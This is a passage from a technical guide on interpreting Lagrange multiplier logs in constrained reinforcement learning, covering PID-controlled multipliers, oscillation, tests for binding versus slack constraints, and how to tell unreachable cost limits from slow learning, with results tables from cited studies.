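A PID multiplier needs a different reading because part of it depends on the current cost. Suppose the limit is 25, K_P = 0.25 and the integral part is 2. If one batch of episodes has a cost of 15, the proportional part is −2.5 and λ drops to zero, although the accumulated violations alone would give a penalty of 2. If the next batch has a cost of 35, λ jumps to about 4.5. Neither value is a good measure of how tightly the constraint binds. Once the cost has settled at the limit, the proportional and derivative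 parts vanish and λ equals the integral part, so the integral part is the one to compare with the slope of the cost-return curve. It should have its own line in the log. The bound on average excess also still holds in terms of the integral part, I. Over K updates, the average excess is at most the rise in I divided by K.

Reading a multiplier updated with momentum takes similar care, because λ is again more than a plain sum of violations. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) proves that momentum methods are special cases of its proportional-integral update.

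Later evidence on PID control is mixed. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update with proportional-integral control on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 in the first version of their study (October 2025). The table gives the share of training steps with a cost above the limit, counted from when the run first reached it.

| Task | Plain update | Proportional-integral control |
|---|---|---|
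| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The PID-controlled multiplier was smoother on all four tasks but reduced violations on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem instead of solving it, because the gains also need careful tuning.

They tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001, which probably explains much of the result. An excess of 25 raises the integral part by 0.0025 per update, so λ takes 400 such updates to rise by 1. The proportional part is no larger than one update's worth of the integral part, so it adds almost no damping. λ was probably smooth because it moved slowly, not because it was damped. This supports their point about tuning more than it counts against PID control itself.

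### When the ideal multiplier does not identify a safe policy

The policy may violate the constraint even at the ideal λ, because several policies can be equally good at that value, as in the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

With a cost limit of 30, the best blend of the two earlier policies is an equal one. The fast policy has return 40 and cost 50, and the cautious policy has return 20 and cost 10, so an equal blend has return 30 and cost 30. But at the ideal λ of 0.5, every blend scores the same. A lower λ favours the fast policy, and a higher λ favours the cautious one.

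With η = 0.001, training could end up alternating between λ = 0.49, where the fast policy's excess of 20 raises λ by 0.02, and λ = 0.51, where the cautious policy lowers it by the same amount. Smoothed curves would show the correct multiplier of 0.5, cost of 30 and return of 30, but the policy saved at the end would have a cost of either 50 or 10.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. For any fixed λ, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, but the solution to a constrained problem often has to randomise. When it does, a deterministic policy and a randomising one are both among the best at the ideal λ. In the spring model, a tie corresponds to zero curvature and therefore zero friction, so the swings don't die out. The problem doesn't arise when only one policy is best at the ideal λ, as in run A.

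They also prove that if λ keeps updating while the system is in use, as their method allows, and the policy is optimal for each value of λ, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average return is then within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its requirement.

Another remedy is to save many policies during training and pick one at random for each episode. Averaging their parameters is not a substitute, because the averaged network may behave unlike any of them.

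### When to use averages and when to use the last value

In an oscillating run, the average of λ over one or more whole cycles after the early climb is a better estimate of the ideal multiplier than the last value, which depends mostly on where in the cycle training stopped. Neither is a good estimate while λ is still trending in one direction.

The average cost needs more careful interpretation. If λ starts and ends an interval at the same value without touching zero, the average cost over that interval must equal the limit, because λ accumulates the difference between the two. If λ did touch zero, the average is lower. An average cost at the limit over a full cycle therefore follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence about any particular policy. More generally, *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* shows that the long-run average cost meets the limit whenever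 λ grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of updates, even if λ oscillates a lot.

If people intend to deploy a single saved policy, the relevant measure is that policy's own cost in a fresh evaluation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which oscillation left a standard method's last policy in violation of its constraint. Two modified methods damped the oscillation and ended with policies that met the constraint, although one gave up a little reward. Evaluating checkpoints from different points in the cycle shows how much the stopping time matters.

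### Starting values, floors and ceilings

The starting value λ_0 stays in the running sum until clipping removes it or violations of the opposite sign cancel it. In a slack run with the plain rule, this takes about λ_0/(η(d − J_C)) updates. With λ_0 = 1 and η = 0.01, it takes 20 updates if the cost is 5 below the limit and 1,000 if the cost is 0.1 below. Spoor and colleagues started λ at 0.001 in the first version of their study and at 1 in the later one, so early multipliers from the two versions aren't comparable.

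Starting λ at a good value won't necessarily prevent oscillation. Baelde held λ at its ideal value for the first 5,000 steps of some runs. At three increasing strengths of the environmental cycle, 2, 4 and 8 out of ten runs with the hold locked into an oscillation, compared with 1, 4 and 10 without it.

λ usually has a floor at zero, so it stops falling there even if the cost stays below the limit. After 1,000 updates far below the limit, λ is the same as if it had only just reached zero, and it begins to rise as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. Without the floor, λ would first have to climb back from a large negative value. The floor also means that you can't tell from a λ of zero how far below the limit the cost has been.

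Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used a sweep to set the ceiling on their multiplier, λ. They study policies whose network weights stay fixed after training and which adapt to a new task using their record of earlier episodes. Their method makes actions with a high predicted cost, ĉ, less likely, in proportion to e^(−λĉ). The multiplier starts at zero and changes after each episode according to how far the cost was above or below the budget. Its path therefore comes from deployment rather than training, but the update has the same form.

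For each environment, they tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. They set the ceiling at the largest tested value up to which the return stayed above 75% of its level at λ = 0. The ceiling was 1 in a grid world and 10 or 30 in two navigation tasks and two running tasks. The average multiplier then peaked at 0.25 to 0.46 of the ceiling and slowly declined. It peaked within the first three episodes in the navigation and running tasks and around the tenth in the grid world.

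A peak so far below the ceiling suggests that the ceiling didn't limit λ in most episodes. But these values are averages over many tasks and budgets, so λ may have reached the ceiling in individual deployments. The share of updates with λ at the ceiling would show how often that happened.

The 75% rule limits the loss of return, but it doesn't guarantee that λ can rise high enough to meet the cost limit. In run A's problem, the return at a given λ is 50 − λ²/2, so the rule would put the ceiling on λ at about 5. This ceiling is high enough for a cost limit of 6, which needs λ = 4. A limit of 3 needs λ = 7, so the run would get stuck at a cost of 5 even though the vehicle can achieve a cost of 3.

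Raising λ also may not reduce the harm, even when λ is below its ceiling. In the sweep by Kwon and colleagues, larger multipliers sometimes increased the share of episodes over budget in the navigation tasks. With a simulated ant, switching from λ = 0 to the adaptive multiplier reduced that share from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08. The method predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can't account for harm that an action causes later.

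### Path shapes and what to check next

The table assumes the plain update rule unless it mentions PID control. Most shapes of the multiplier's path have more than one explanation. Unending growth needs the fullest discussion because either slow learning or an unreachable limit can cause it.

| Path of λ | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| At zero throughout, cost below the limit | Slack constraint, or a recorded cost that misses the harm | Train without the constraint and measure the harm separately |
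| Positive and falling, cost below the limit | Leftover from earlier violations or from the starting value | Continue until λ reaches zero or the cost returns to the limit |
| Positive and flat, cost below the limit | A floor, or a rule that counts only positive violations | Read the update rule and the value of λ before clipping |
| Rising, cost above the limit but falling | Normal catching up, or the first part of an oscillation | Continue until the cost crosses the limit and λ turns |
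| Rising steadily, cost flat above the limit | Unreachable limit, slow learning, or a penalty that barely affects the policy | Measure the effective weight of the cost |
| Flat at the ceiling, cost above the limit | Unreachable limit, or a ceiling that is too low | Raise the ceiling and see whether the cost falls |
| Regular swings, a quarter of a cycle behind the cost | λ step size too large for the policy's, or a cycle in the environment | Freeze λ at its average, or change η and compare the length of the cycles |
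| Swings that repeatedly touch zero | Binding constraint with strong oscillation, or a slack one with noisy measurements | See whether the cost rises above the limit while λ is zero |
| Nearly flat, while the cost jumps between two levels | A tie between policies at the ideal λ | Evaluate several checkpoints separately |
| Sharp jumps under PID control | The proportional part is responding to noisy costs | Plot the integral part alone |
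| Settled at a positive value, cost steady at the limit | Binding constraint, possibly on the wrong cost | Compare λ with the slope of the cost-return curve and measure the harm separately |

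## Telling a binding constraint from a slack one

Complementary slackness says that if the multiplier λ is positive at the optimum, the cost is exactly at the limit. No real log meets that condition exactly, because measured costs are noisy and training usually stops before it has fully converged. To apply the condition to a run, you need to decide in advance how close to the limit the cost must be to count as at the limit, and how far above zero λ must be to count as positive.

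### A test with tolerances

The test uses averages over a late window of training, such as the last 5%, which Spoor and colleagues use. If the curves oscillate, the window should cover at least one full cycle. The test also needs a tolerance band around the cost limit. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, accepted one percentage point around a 70% target in a classification task. The cost is at the limit if the whole confidence interval for its average lies inside the band, and below the limit if the whole interval lies below the band. If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the test is inconclusive.

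The table applies a 10% band around the limit of 25, from 22.5 to 27.5, to some of the results that Spoor and colleagues report for that limit. The 95% intervals are calculated from the spread across ten runs.

| Task and method | Average cost | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, plain update | 25.5 | 25.1 to 25.9 | At the limit |
| Goal, proportional-integral control | 30.8 | 29.4 to 32.3 | Above |
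| Circle, fixed penalty | 4.8 | 1.9 to 7.6 | Below |
| Circle, plain update | 19.9 | 14.4 to 25.5 | Undecided |
| Half-cheetah, proportional-integral control | 16.8 | 0 to 37.0 | Undecided |

The plain update on the goal task shows why the band is necessary. Its interval excludes 25, so an ordinary significance test would find a difference from the limit, even though the difference is only 2%. The half-cheetah's interval includes both 25 and costs close to zero, so it is too wide to support a verdict. These intervals describe a method's average over many runs. Judging a single run requires an interval computed from that run's own episodes.

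An average λ above zero does not by itself show that a constraint is binding, because noise in the measured costs can raise λ even when the constraint is slack. Suppose the best policy for reward alone has a cost 1 below the limit, each measured cost has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, and η is 0.01. Even if the policy never reacts to λ, λ will average about 0.44 and be at zero in only about 13% of updates, because clipping stops it from falling below zero but still lets it rise. So λ is clearly positive only if it stays away from zero throughout the window. If it keeps returning to zero, this part of the test is inconclusive.

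The size of λ matters too. Loosening the limit by u can add at most λu to the return. If λu is negligible even for the largest u under consideration, it makes little difference whether the constraint is technically binding.

With the plain update rule, a steady positive λ already guarantees that the cost used in the updates averages close to the limit. Testing the cost as well adds evidence only if the cost comes from separate evaluation episodes.

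When λ is positive and the cost is below the band, it is enough to wait λ/(ηδ) updates, where δ is how far the band extends below the limit. With λ = 3, η = 0.01 and δ = 2.5, that is 120 updates. By then, either λ has reached zero or the average cost has come back to within 2.5 of the limit.

### The four combinations

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for automated driving, interprets the multiplier λ on its own. Zero means a situation is safe, a finite value means it is on the boundary, and a value above a chosen threshold means it is unsafe. Checking the cost as well distinguishes cases that λ alone does not.

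| Late λ | Late cost | Most likely meaning | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | At the limit | Binding | A recorded cost that misses part of the harm |
| Zero | Below the limit | Slack | A rule that resets λ, another penalty, or a policy that does very little |
| Positive | Below the limit | Penalty left over from earlier violations | A fixed penalty, or a rule that lowers λ too rarely |
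| Near zero | At the limit | Binding at almost no loss of return, or only just slack | A small λ with a large effective weight, or a cost that is still rising |

*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) documents a leftover penalty outside reinforcement learning. A small network had to recognise handwritten digits using at most 30% of its connections. After the network reached 30%, the penalty kept removing connections that the constraint allowed, which could reduce accuracy for no benefit.

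The remedy in that work, called a dual restart, sets λ to zero as soon as the constraint is met. A zero multiplier then no longer implies that the constraint is slack. In the slowed version of run A, λ reaches 10.2 just as the cost falls to the limit. A restart would set it to zero then, and the vehicle would soon speed up past the limit again. Just after the restart, the log would show a zero multiplier and a cost below the limit, although the constraint binds. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* points out that restarts depend on knowing exactly whether the constraint is met. That is possible for a count of connections, but not for a cost estimated from a few episodes.

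Some update rules keep λ positive long after the requirement is met. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes another hybrid-vehicle controller, trained with a target for the battery's final charge. λ rises after any batch with a violation and decays only after a batch with none. If 5% of trips miss the target and a batch contains 64 trips, about 96% of batches include a violation. λ would then rise after almost every batch, even if the requirement were only that 90% of trips meet the target. A λ near zero would not show that the requirement is slack either, because the method also applies fixed penalties for violations and a separate, adaptive weight that ranks compliant trips above the others.

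The cost can also look low while λ is positive because the reader is comparing it with the wrong limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train under a stricter limit than they need, so that individual runs are more likely to comply. If the real requirement is 25 and training used a limit of 20, a cost of 20 is below the requirement but at the limit used to update λ.

When λ is near zero and the cost is at the limit, the effective weight is the first thing to check. In the gridworld of Girgis and colleagues, described earlier, small multipliers had a large influence because of how the program normalised the signals. If the effective weight is also small, the constraint probably reduces return only slightly, and changing the limit will show by how much.

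### Loosening and tightening the limit

Changing the limit tests a verdict directly. Two branches start from the same late checkpoint, one with a changed limit and the other with the original limit as a control. For a change of size u, the predictions are as follows.

| Change | If binding | If slack |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen by u | Cost rises towards the new limit, λ falls, return rises by at most λu | No lasting change in cost or return |
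| Tighten by u | Cost falls to the new limit, λ rises, return falls by at least λu | No change until the limit drops below the current cost |
| Remove the constraint | Cost passes the old limit and return rises | Cost stays below the old limit |

In run A, loosening the limit from 6 to 7 raises the return from 42 to 45.5, a gain of 3.5, which is within the maximum of 4 implied by λ. Tightening the limit from 6 to 5 lowers the return to 37.5, a loss of 4.5. In run B, where the limit is 12 and the vehicle's cost is 10, tightening has no effect until the limit falls below 10. Tightening the limit step by step therefore measures how much room a slack constraint has.

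The change in the limit should be several times larger than the uncertainty in the average cost, or noise will hide the response. If the cost doesn't move after the limit is loosened, λ will reach zero within λ/(ηu) updates, which is 60 updates for λ = 3, η = 0.01 and u = 5. If the cost still hasn't risen when λ reaches zero, the policy is training on reward alone and the test has become a removal test, which takes longer.

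If λ is already zero and the cost is well below the limit, loosening or removing the constraint adds no evidence. The combined reward r − λc stays the same, so both branches receive the same training signal. Only tightening the constraint, or training a new run without it from the start, can add evidence.

Cost is usually a better guide than return to whether a constraint is binding. *SB-TRPO* (2025) aims for zero cost, but also tested competing methods with the cost limit raised to 15. On the easier tasks, costs rose in line with the new limit, so the stricter limit had clearly been holding them down. Return barely improved, and someone who watched only return could have called the constraint slack. On harder tasks, return rose modestly and safety clearly worsened.

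Performance can even get worse when a limit is loosened. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano under actuator power limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, with three runs of 5 million steps at each. With CPO, a method that builds the limit into each policy update, the two strictest limits gave lower reward and less accurate playing. With another method, CUP, the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing. Loosening a limit can't lower the best achievable return, so the CUP result must reflect incomplete training, chance, or a difference between accuracy and the reward used in training.

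In some systems, the policy receives the limit as an input, so the test requires no retraining. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised the limit from 1 to 3 to 10 within a single episode. The cost stayed below each limit, and the reward improved as the limit loosened. This shows that the trained policy uses the limit it receives, but not what a policy trained under only one of those limits would have learned.

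Other programs already tighten the limit during training. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a multiple of the intended limit and lowers it in equal steps over the early epochs, so that the policy explores before it settles into safe behaviour. If the multiple were 2 and the intended limit 25, the limit would fall from 50 to 25. A cost that stayed at 18 throughout would suggest that the constraint is slack, but if the cost started falling with the limit once the limit reached 40, that would suggest that any limit below 40 binds, at least for the policy at that stage.

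### Removing the constraint from a late checkpoint

For the removal test, developers resume training from a late checkpoint with λ fixed at zero. If the constraint was binding, the cost should rise above the old limit.

The reward and cost gradients, g_R and g_C, predict how fast the cost will change. A policy step of size α along g_R changes the cost by about α g_R·g_C. The dot product is positive if the changes that raise return also raise cost. In run A at a speed of 6, the reward gradient is 4 and the cost gradient is 1. With α = 0.02, the cost rises by 0.08 in the first update and is 1 above the limit after about 15 updates. If the dot product is close to zero, the cost should change little at first, though the policy may still find a riskier strategy later.

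A policy can also stop changing late in training for reasons unrelated to the constraint. Many programs shrink the policy's step size towards zero by the end of training, which would make almost any constraint look slack. Low exploration and penalties for moving away from a reference policy have a similar effect. The branch should therefore restore the step size and exploration from the middle of the run. A reasonable minimum length for the branch is the number of updates the cost took to climb from its starting level to its early peak in the main run. If the cost never climbed in the main run, a new unconstrained run is a better test.

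Fixing λ at zero also has to remove the whole constraint, which it doesn't always do. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AP-GRPO*, trained speech models to recover the intended words from recordings of people with conditions such as ALS and Parkinson's disease. A speech recogniser first picks out the words it is confident about, called anchors. The constraint requires the model's transcripts to score at least 0.95 on average for anchor coverage, g, which is 1 when a transcript contains every anchor. The training reward is

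log g + R_inter,

where R_inter measures how well the text between anchors matches the sound. The method normalises this reward and g separately within each group of transcripts, then adds μ times the normalised g, where μ is the multiplier.

Anchor coverage therefore affects training through both μ and the reward. The slope of log g is 1/g, which is about 1.05 at the threshold and 2 when g is 0.5. Even at μ = 0, the reward favours transcripts that keep more anchors, which Zhang and colleagues present as an advantage. As a result, a removal test on μ alone would understate the constraint's influence. The cost might stay within the limit only because the same requirement is still in the reward.

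Their closest experiment used the ALS recordings and compared three treatments of μ.

| Multiplier | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0.493 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.470 |
| Adaptive | 0.289 |

The adaptive multiplier clearly helped, but the run labeled "no constraint" (μ = 0) still has log g in its reward. That run also never had the multiplier, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the multiplier were removed late in training. A separate run without log g kept the adaptive multiplier and had an error rate of 0.690. No run in the comparison kept the sound-matching reward while removing both log g and the multiplier.

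Zhang and colleagues read the level of μ as a sign of how hard the anchors are to preserve. It rose to about 1.5 for cerebral palsy and oscillated around 1 for ALS. But μ starts at 1 and, like the multiplier in Kancheti and colleagues' work, falls very slowly once the requirement is met, so a level near 1 may partly reflect the starting value.

### Three ways to end up below the limit

The cost can be below the limit with λ at zero for three reasons, and each has different implications if conditions change. The task may never reward harmful behaviour. The constraint may have steered the policy early in training and then become slack. Or the policy may be so cautious or incapable that it incurs no cost. We can tell these cases apart by looking at the early part of the log, the return and a run trained without the constraint from the start together.

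| Record | No pressure towards harm | Steered early, now idle | Too cautious or incapable |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Zero once the starting value has worn off | Positive early, then zero | Often large early, sometimes still positive |
| Early cost | Below the limit | Above the limit, then falling | May drop quickly to almost nothing |
| Return | Same as without the constraint | Good, though perhaps not the best possible | Very low |
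| Unconstrained run from the start | Stays below the limit | Exceeds the limit, at least for a time | Earns much more at a higher cost, or also fails to learn |

The driving task in Girgis and colleagues' experiments put little pressure on the model to run traffic lights. In preliminary experiments the model almost always obeyed them, so the researchers left traffic-light compliance out of the explicit objectives, except in runs that trained directly on the benchmark's overall score. They still measured compliance, and the table compares it with the 99% rate they required for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the correct direction.

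| Model | Real scenes | Synthetic recovery scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.993 | 0.981 |
| Unconstrained, equal weights, signals combined first | 0.989 | 0.968 |
| Trained on the overall score, which includes traffic lights | 0.990 | 0.969 |
| Three other constraints, each signal normalised first | 0.998 | 0.986 |

Dropping the traffic-light constraint looks sound on real scenes. Compliance stayed around 99% without any constraint, and including traffic lights in the reward made almost no difference. The drop from 0.993 to 0.989 is about two of the 450 test scenes. On the synthetic scenes, unconstrained training raised the violation rate from 1.9% to 3.2%, which is about 70 of the 5,462 scenes if all count equally. So there was some pressure towards running lights, at least in unusual situations. The three remaining constraints seem to have offset it, perhaps because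 a car that stays in its lane and avoids collisions also tends to stop when it should. A constraint that is slack alongside others may therefore bind without them.

A limit can also be so high that the constraint is always slack. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* notes that its constraint is vacuous when the limit allows 100% of connections or more. A limit above the highest value the constrained quantity can reach never has an effect, so that value is worth calculating before any run.

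A constraint is harder to classify if it steered the policy early in training but no longer does. Suppose a robot can take a short route past hazards for a return of 40 or a longer, safe route for 35. The multiplier λ rises early, and the robot learns the safe route. λ then falls to zero, but the robot stays on that route because every small deviation earns less. Removing the constraint now would change nothing, but a run without it from the start would find the short route and break the limit. By the definition used here, the constraint binds because the best policy for reward alone violates it. It is slack only for small changes to the current policy. The main clue in the log is the early peak in λ, which won't appear if the log covers only the end of training.

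When an agent keeps its cost low by doing little, its return is also low. On the button task with a limit of 10, the plain update in the study by Spoor and colleagues ended with an average cost of 7.78 but a return of only 0.47, because the robot hardly pressed any buttons. Raising the limit to 25 increased the return about twelvefold, to 5.59, so the constraint had a large effect at the limit of 10 even though the average cost was below it.

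*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem on several simulated robot tasks. A limit of zero led to very few failures but also hurt performance, so the experiments used a limit of 0.1 instead. If loosening the limit doesn't help and an unconstrained run also gets almost no reward, the policy is incapable, and you can't tell from the log how the constraint would affect a competent one. The ant trained under a fixed penalty, described earlier, had a low cost for much the same reason.

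The direction of the policy updates can show that training is too cautious before it ends. *SB-TRPO* measured the angle between each update and the gradient of the return. For CPO and the related C-TRPO, the angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so their updates did little to improve reward and sometimes reduced it. The paper attributes this to long periods of recovery from violations. A low safety cost with such angles suggests that training is suppressing the cost without teaching the policy the task.

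### Whether to keep a slack constraint

Keeping a slack constraint adds little overhead. Ramirez and colleagues measured 5.2% extra training time on a small classification task and 1.6% on a larger one, though the overhead would be higher if scoring the safety cost required human labels or another model. Keeping the constraint means it can take effect if later training creates pressure towards harm, as the collision constraint did in the driving experiments.

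The protection is slow, however, because λ rises from zero only as violations accumulate. That delay may be acceptable in simulation but not on a real road. The protection also ends with training unless λ keeps updating after deployment.

Ramirez and colleagues give accountability as another reason to keep the limit. People can check and dispute a stated limit, and they can see when it is relaxed. If developers drop the limit because it was slack, people may not notice when a later version of the system exceeds it. Developers can preserve much of this accountability by continuing to measure the cost and report it against the limit.

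Keeping a slack constraint can interfere with training. Noise can hold its λ above zero, which reduces the return without improving safety, and where the weights sum to one, every extra constraint competes with the others for weight. The larger danger is that people mistake a limit that training never tested for a working safeguard. A report that the system "satisfied its traffic-light constraint" would sound like evidence that training had taught it to stop at red lights, even if λ had been zero throughout. A constraint that never affected training also can't have prepared the policy for situations that training didn't include.

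Developers can test whether a slack constraint would work if needed by copying the run and lowering the limit below the current cost. λ should then rise and the cost should fall. In run B, a limit of 9 should bring λ to 1 and the cost from 10 to 9. If λ rises but the cost doesn't fall, either the constraint offered no protection at the old limit or the policy cannot reach the new one.

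## Telling an unreachable limit from slow learning

When λ keeps rising and the cost stays above the limit, either no policy can meet the limit or training hasn't found one that does. Mistaking slow learning for an unreachable limit leads people to loosen the limit and accept harm that more training could have prevented. The opposite mistake wastes compute and can leave a policy that does nothing useful.

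### Why λ grows, and what else makes it grow

Suppose every available policy has a cost at least ε above the limit d. Each update then adds at least ηε to the multiplier, so after K updates

λ_K ≥ λ_0 + Kηε.

The Lagrangian gives the same result. No policy's Lagrangian can exceed R_max − λε, where R_max is the highest achievable return. This bound keeps falling as λ rises, so no finite λ is optimal. Paternain and colleagues therefore treat the multiplier of an infeasible problem as infinite.

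A steadily rising λ doesn't prove that the limit is unreachable, because a finite run shows only that the cost has been too high so far. With a limit of 25, a cost stuck at 32 makes λ rise in the same straight line whether 32 is the lowest achievable cost or just the point where learning stalled. If the cost is still falling, the line bends, but noise can hide the bend. When single measurements have a standard deviation of 10, averages over 400 updates have a standard error of 0.5, so a fall of less than about 1.4 between two such averages could be due to chance.

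| Cause of the rising λ | What the records may show | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Cost still falling, perhaps very slowly | Train for longer |
| Penalty barely affects the policy | Small effective weight of the cost | Correct the scaling |
| Poor exploration | Almost the same cost in every attempt at a situation | Vary the actions more, or start from a cautious controller |
| Network too small, or missing information | Similar cost plateau in every run | Enlarge the network or add inputs |
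| Cost model blind to the harm | Predicted cost low, measured cost high | Compare predictions with measurements |
| Unreachable limit | Cost flat whatever else changes | Train on cost alone, and look for a physical reason |

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of slow learning in which a simulated car was trained to brake for an obstacle. After 50 training steps, the policy let the car reach a state from which it could no longer meet the constraint. After 10,000 steps, with the same car and constraint, the problem had essentially disappeared.

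In the gridworld of Paternain and colleagues, the agent could not learn to cross safely at all when its policy had to treat large blocks of squares alike. The limit was unreachable because the policy was too simple, so the remedy was a finer policy rather than a looser limit. In the driving experiment of Girgis and colleagues, described earlier, the penalty barely affected the policy until they changed the order of normalisation.

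### A bound from a policy known to be safe

The upper bound on the ideal multiplier λ⋆ from the first section helps to separate these causes, and its proof is short. Let the known safe policy have return R_s and cost d − δ, where δ is its margin. With no duality gap, its Lagrangian at λ⋆ can't exceed the best feasible return J⋆(d), so

J⋆(d) ≥ R_s + λ⋆δ, and therefore λ⋆ ≤ (J⋆(d) − R_s)/δ.

*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves this bound for constrained Markov decision processes. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) extends it to several constraints. If a single policy satisfies every limit with a margin of at least δ, the same bound applies to the sum of the multipliers.

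The λ in a log can exceed the ideal one because training is imperfect. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, allow for this in a study of mobile networks with limits on energy use and on how often phones switch between base stations. Let e be the amount by which the current policy's Lagrangian falls short of the best possible at the current λ. Their argument implies that while the cost is at or above the limit,

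λ ≤ (J_R − R_s + e)/δ,

where J_R is the current policy's return. If λ is much larger than (J_R − R_s)/δ, then e must be large, which means that the training algorithm is doing its job badly.

In the first section's example, with a limit of 25, a cautious policy with a return of 10 and a cost of 15 showed that λ⋆ was at most 3. Suppose the log shows λ at 12, with a return of 45 and a cost of 32. The current policy's Lagrangian is 45 − 12 × (32 − 25) = −39, while the cautious policy's is 10 − 12 × (15 − 25) = 130. Training is supposed to maximise this quantity, but the current policy is 169 below the cautious one. The limit is reachable because the cautious policy already meets it, so the fault lies in the training or the network.

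Delay alone can push λ moderately above the bound. In run A, driving at a speed of 2 gives a return of 18 with a margin of 4, so the bound is (42 − 18)/4 = 6. In the slowed version of that run, λ peaked at 10.2, and the vehicle still reached the limit. Noise in the measured costs can also push λ somewhat higher, because the proof by Jeong and colleagues uses expected costs. A λ several times the bound, with a cost that has stopped falling, is much stronger evidence of a training failure.

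The bound is no help when the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, because no policy can have a margin below the limit. For the same reason, λ can never fall under the plain rule, so even a policy that violates the constraint only once in a thousand episodes makes λ rise forever.

A similar comparison could in principle prove that a limit is unreachable. A policy that meets the limit has a Lagrangian at least as high as its return, whatever λ is. So if the best Lagrangian at some λ is below the lowest possible return, no policy meets the limit. In run C, where the lowest possible return is 18, the Lagrangian falls below it at update 8, before the cost stops falling at update 21. But the proof requires the best Lagrangian at that λ, and a real run gives only the one that training found.

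### Training on cost alone

An extra run that drops the reward and trains the policy only to minimise cost can settle whether the limit is unreachable or learning is slow. It should use the same network, inputs, simulator and starting states as the main run. Its lowest cost estimates the floor, the lowest cost any available policy can achieve.

If the cost-only policy's cost is below the limit, the limit is reachable, and that policy can serve as the safe policy that the bound on λ⋆ requires. For example, if the limit is 25, the cost-only policy has a cost of 12 and a return of 3, and the unconstrained return is 40, then λ⋆ is at most (40 − 3)/(25 − 12), or about 2.8.

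The cost-only policy may just stand still, so this result doesn't show that the system can do its task within the limit. The policy can also exploit the rules of the simulation. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, the policy may learn to fall over at once to avoid further cost. The floor should also come from fresh episodes, since the lowest reading among many noisy checkpoints is usually too low.

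A cost-only run that stays above the limit is weaker evidence than one that gets below it. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, train policies on safety alone, with no task reward. They point out that if nothing in the environment is random, one safe run from a given start proves that safety is possible there, while an unsafe run may only reflect a poor policy. On a set of simulated robot tasks, their method learned to stay safe from over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best earlier method, so many of the earlier method's failures were due to its training rather than to impossible starting conditions.

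Training without the reward removes the conflict between reward and cost, but poor exploration, a small network or missing information can still keep the cost high. The lowest cost measured this way may therefore be higher than the lowest achievable cost. Failure to meet the limit is stronger evidence that the limit is unreachable if it recurs with new seeds, another algorithm, a larger network, or training that starts from a cautious hand-written controller.

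Proof that a limit is unreachable has to come from the environment. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If 8% of simulated episodes start at that speed with a stationary obstacle less than 40 metres ahead, and the car can only brake, no policy can keep the collision rate below 8%. A limit of 5% would be impossible to meet however long training lasted.

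### Experiments with strict limits

Published results at very low limits at first seem to show that those limits are impossible. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) set a cost limit of zero on tasks in which a simulated robot pushes a box past obstacles to a goal. Earlier work on this benchmark had used a limit of 25. The paper's method learns where the robot should go next and leaves the path to a planner that avoids obstacles. The table compares this method with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. Each cell gives the share of successful episodes, followed by the average cost.

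| Robot and difficulty level | With planner | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, 1 | 0.55, 0.00 | 0.01, 1.41 | 0.05, 0.00 |
| Point, 1 | 0.84, 0.00 | 0.00, 8.34 | 0.08, 1.39 |
| Car, 1 | 0.88, 0.00 | 0.02, 2.28 | 0.11, 3.64 |
| Ant, 1 | 0.79, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Point, 2 | 0.57, 0.00 | 0.03, 4.81 | 0.02, 4.73 |
| Car, 2 | 0.58, 0.25 | 0.01, 54.02 | 0.00, 7.28 |

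The Lagrangian methods almost never finished the task, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The limit was within reach, or very nearly so, since the planner-based method recorded no cost in four of the six tasks while completing more than half of its episodes. On the ant task, both Lagrangian methods met the limit but never succeeded. In ten trials on a real robot arm, neither the planner-based method nor TRPO-Lagrangian incurred any cost, but the planner-based method pushed the box to the goal eight times and TRPO-Lagrangian never did.

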